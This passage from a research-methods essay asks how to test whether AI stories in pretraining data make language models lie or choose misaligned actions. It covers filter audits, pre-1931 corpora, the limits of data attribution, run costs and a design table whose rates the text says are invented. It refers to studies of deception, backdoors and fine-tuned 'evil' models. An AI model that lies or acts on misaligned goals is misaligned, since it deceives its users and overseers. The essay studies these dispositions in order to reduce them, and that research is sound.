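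Stricter filters also remove more neutral text, so only the added-document control can show whether a drop at the strictest setting comes from removing the stories.

### Auditing the survivors

Researchers can run a stronger classifier on the documents that passed the filter. This lets them estimate how many target documents survived instead of guessing, but it can't show whether that number is enough to produce the behavior. The classifier is most useful for finding the missed documents, so that researchers can remove them and later add them back to test the effect of a realistic dose. Documents that the first filter caught are a poor substitute in that test because they are more explicit than the ones it missed.

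Certifying a very low miss rate requires checking millions of documents, as calculated earlier, and a large classifier could use more computing power than the pretraining run. Researchers can avoid most of that computation by rereading only the documents that scored just below the threshold, but this misses indirect ones that scored near zero.

An audit must also use evidence that the filter did not use. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a classical Chinese model limited to old texts, makes this point about its own corpus. The cleaned text contained no markers of later writing, but the cleaning rules had used those same markers, so their absence showed only that the rules had run.

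*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) gives an example using Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Kocur's rules removed all 331 remaining documents that contained "hitler". He then checked one source, a library of transcribed literature, against its catalogue and found 90 documents that were certainly later than 1918, mostly modern translations. Such documents need not contain any modern words. Counting every doubtful case from that library raises the number to 1,116, or 0.38% of the corpus. The other 99% of the documents are scans, which could still include later text that has no modern vocabulary or dates.

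Where stricter filtering is impractical, selective gradient masking might reduce what the model learns from the missed documents instead.

### Text from before the source existed

A date limit excludes a source without relying on a classifier to recognize it. Several groups now pretrain models only on old text. *talkie*, one of the largest of these models, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Its release page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913.

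Some text from after the cutoff still gets into the training data. An early report on *talkie* noted that it could name the US president of 1936. Luo and colleagues tested several models with date cutoffs on 1,744 questions about historical events. By their looser standard, the chat version of *talkie* gave correct information about 53.3% of events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, on the founding of Czechoslovakia and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that the library had filed under their first year of publication.

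Modern tools can also leak present-day facts and ideas into a model. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that *talkie*'s developers used conventional text recognition on scanned pages because newer AI tools can insert present-day facts. But they also used a language model as a judge in post-training, and a modern judge may reward responses that fit modern ideas of how an assistant behaves.

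With a date limit, a null result is more informative than a positive one, the reverse of the usual case. If *talkie*, told that it is an AI, chose misaligned actions as often as its modern twin, modern stories about AI could hardly be necessary for the behavior. If it chose them less often, the cause could be anything written since 1930. The old corpus still contains artificial villains, such as those in *Frankenstein* (1818) and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which robots wipe out humanity. A model that has never read about computers may also misunderstand the questions and guess.

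Luo et al. and Kocur tested knowledge, vocabulary and general ability, but nobody seems to have run the comparison for a disposition like deceptiveness. The old corpora might be most useful for the added-document control, since they contain almost no stories about AI and researchers could add 250, 2,500 or 25,000. If computation is proportional to parameters times tokens, training TypewriterLM took roughly a quarter as much as one run by Tice et al., and training *talkie* took about nine-tenths as much. Kocur trained three models of up to 349 million parameters for about $104 in total.

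### Estimating influence without retraining

Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular documents contributed to a behavior in a model that already exists. The classic version, the influence function, asks how the behavior would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

influence = −(gradient of the behavior) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on the document)

The gradients describe how each quantity changes as the parameters move, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. In principle, this calculation could identify a source that the filter never targeted, such as novels about human liars, which would be the next thing to remove.

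The method fails when the behavior is saturated, because it measures the effect of a small change. In the formula above, with 500,000 stories in training, one more story raises the behavior by about 200/(500,200)². Multiplying that by 500,000 gives an estimated total effect of 0.04 percentage points, even though removing all the stories would eliminate the behavior.

In experiments, attribution methods also missed a larger share of the responsible documents when many documents taught the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one, and measured what share of those documents each method ranked at the top. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, the share fell from about 90% to below 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. TRAK's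 share also fell to nearly zero when irrelevant documents imitated the wording of the test question. Changing how the methods score tokens raised their results by 35 to 72 points, so some of the weakness is fixable.

Different attribution methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick the method that gives the answer they want. Checking an answer requires retraining, and *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 runs of a small language model to measure the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time.

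Data attribution has identified fine-tuning examples that affect a model's dispositions. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, removing a random 20% of the bad advice left the misalignment rate at about 45%. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples differed between models, so scores from a small model may not apply to a large one. *Concept Influence* (2026) similarly found that training on only the top-scoring 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture.

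### What the runs cost

Most of the tests above need at least one training run per corpus. At the scale of Tice and colleagues, a run takes about 20,000 GPU hours, or $35,000, and each additional seed requires another run per corpus.

The smallest effect we can reliably detect is about 4 × s / √n, where *s* is the standard deviation between seeds and *n* is the number of runs per corpus. The 4 comes from √2 × (1.96 + 0.84), where √2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection. If *s* is 3 points, comparing two corpora requires the following numbers of training runs.

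| Smallest reliable effect | Runs per corpus | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 1 | 40,000 | $70,000 |
| 6 points | 4 | 160,000 | $280,000 |
| 3 points | 16 | 640,000 | $1.1 million |

These figures assume that researchers know *s*. If they estimate it from three runs per corpus, the 4 becomes about 5.3. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained a few seeds on each of many data subsets and averaged the within-subset variances. Using two seeds per subset, they matched the accuracy of a standard five-seed evaluation with two to five times fewer retrainings. A filtering study with four corpora could pool its variance estimates in the same way.

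Using smaller models saves much more computing power. A model a tenth the size, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth as much, or 200 GPU hours. But a tenth of the corpus leaves only 1,000 survivors at 98% recall, so a filter might remove the behavior in the small experiment and fail in the large one. Researchers should put back enough of the removed documents to keep 10,000 survivors. Small models may also barely show the effect, as happened in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

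Repeating only midtraining takes about a tenth of the compute of a full run, or roughly 1,800 GPU hours in the setup of Tice and colleagues. Such a run can't test the effect of removing documents from pretraining, because the starting model has already trained on them, but it can test the effect of adding documents if it starts from a filtered model. Late documents had stronger effects than early ones in that study, so a dose that does nothing in midtraining would probably do nothing when spread over the whole corpus. A dose that has an effect in midtraining is weaker evidence about what the same dose would do when spread out. Early text mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, however, so even the inference from a null result is uncertain.

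Souly and colleagues took a similar shortcut by resuming training from a partially trained model. The result agreed with their full runs, but they tested only backdoors. It is also unclear whether midtraining effects last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies in which the effects persisted through later reinforcement learning and others in which they tended to disappear.

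### A design for the example corpus

Suppose a model lies 40% of the time whether it is trained on all 500,000 stories or only on the 10,000 that survive a 98% filter. Researchers could then train on two more corpora. To make the strict corpus, they use a second classifier that removes 9,000 of the remaining stories and a lot of neutral text, leaving about 1,000 stories. To make the restored corpus, they put the 9,000 stories back but not the neutral text. The table shows the rate of lying that each hypothesis predicts. The numbers are invented and assume that the model lies 5% of the time when the cause is absent.

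| Hypothesis | Full corpus (500,000) | 98% filter (10,000) | Strict (1,000) | Restored (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories have no influence | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Their share of the corpus matters | 40% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| About 5,000 stories are enough | 40% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| About 250 stories are enough | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Neutral text about AI is the cause | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
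| Novels about human liars are enough | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The original null result already counts against the proportional hypothesis, at least in this simple form. Tests on the strict and restored corpora would show whether about 5,000 stories are required, or whether the neutral text has an effect. Three hypotheses still predict 40% for every corpus, so these tests could not distinguish between them.

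To separate "no influence" from "about 250 are enough", researchers need to know how few stories can instill a trait of this kind. They could write stories about AIs with habits that web writing rarely gives them, such as superstition, extreme thrift or vanity. They would add 250 stories about one habit, 2,500 about another and 25,000 about the third to every corpus, rotating the habits between runs. One set of runs would then yield a dose-response curve with almost no extra compute. If 250 stories made a model superstitious, a requirement of 250 for lying would be plausible and the null result would remain ambiguous. If 2,500 had no effect, 1,000 surviving stories would be unlikely to sustain the lying. In the earlier Bayesian example, ruling out requirements below 2,500 would reduce the remaining probability that the stories influence lying from 21% to nearly zero, apart from chance variation.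 The comparison is imperfect because a model also learns about lying from human characters, so it might need fewer stories about machines to start lying.

The novels are harder to rule out because removing them means filtering much of the fiction in the corpus, with the same problems of recall and neutral text. Attribution scores could narrow the search to particular kinds of novel, but confirming the result would require retraining a model.

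With two seeds each, the four corpora need eight runs, or 160,000 GPU hours and about $280,000. If *s* is 3 points, the design reliably detects differences of about 8.5 points, far smaller than the 35-point gaps in the table. Researchers can save a quarter of the cost if they train on the strict corpus first and find that the model still lies 40% of the time with 1,000 stories. They can then skip the restored corpus, because there is no lost behavior that adding back the other 9,000 stories could restore.
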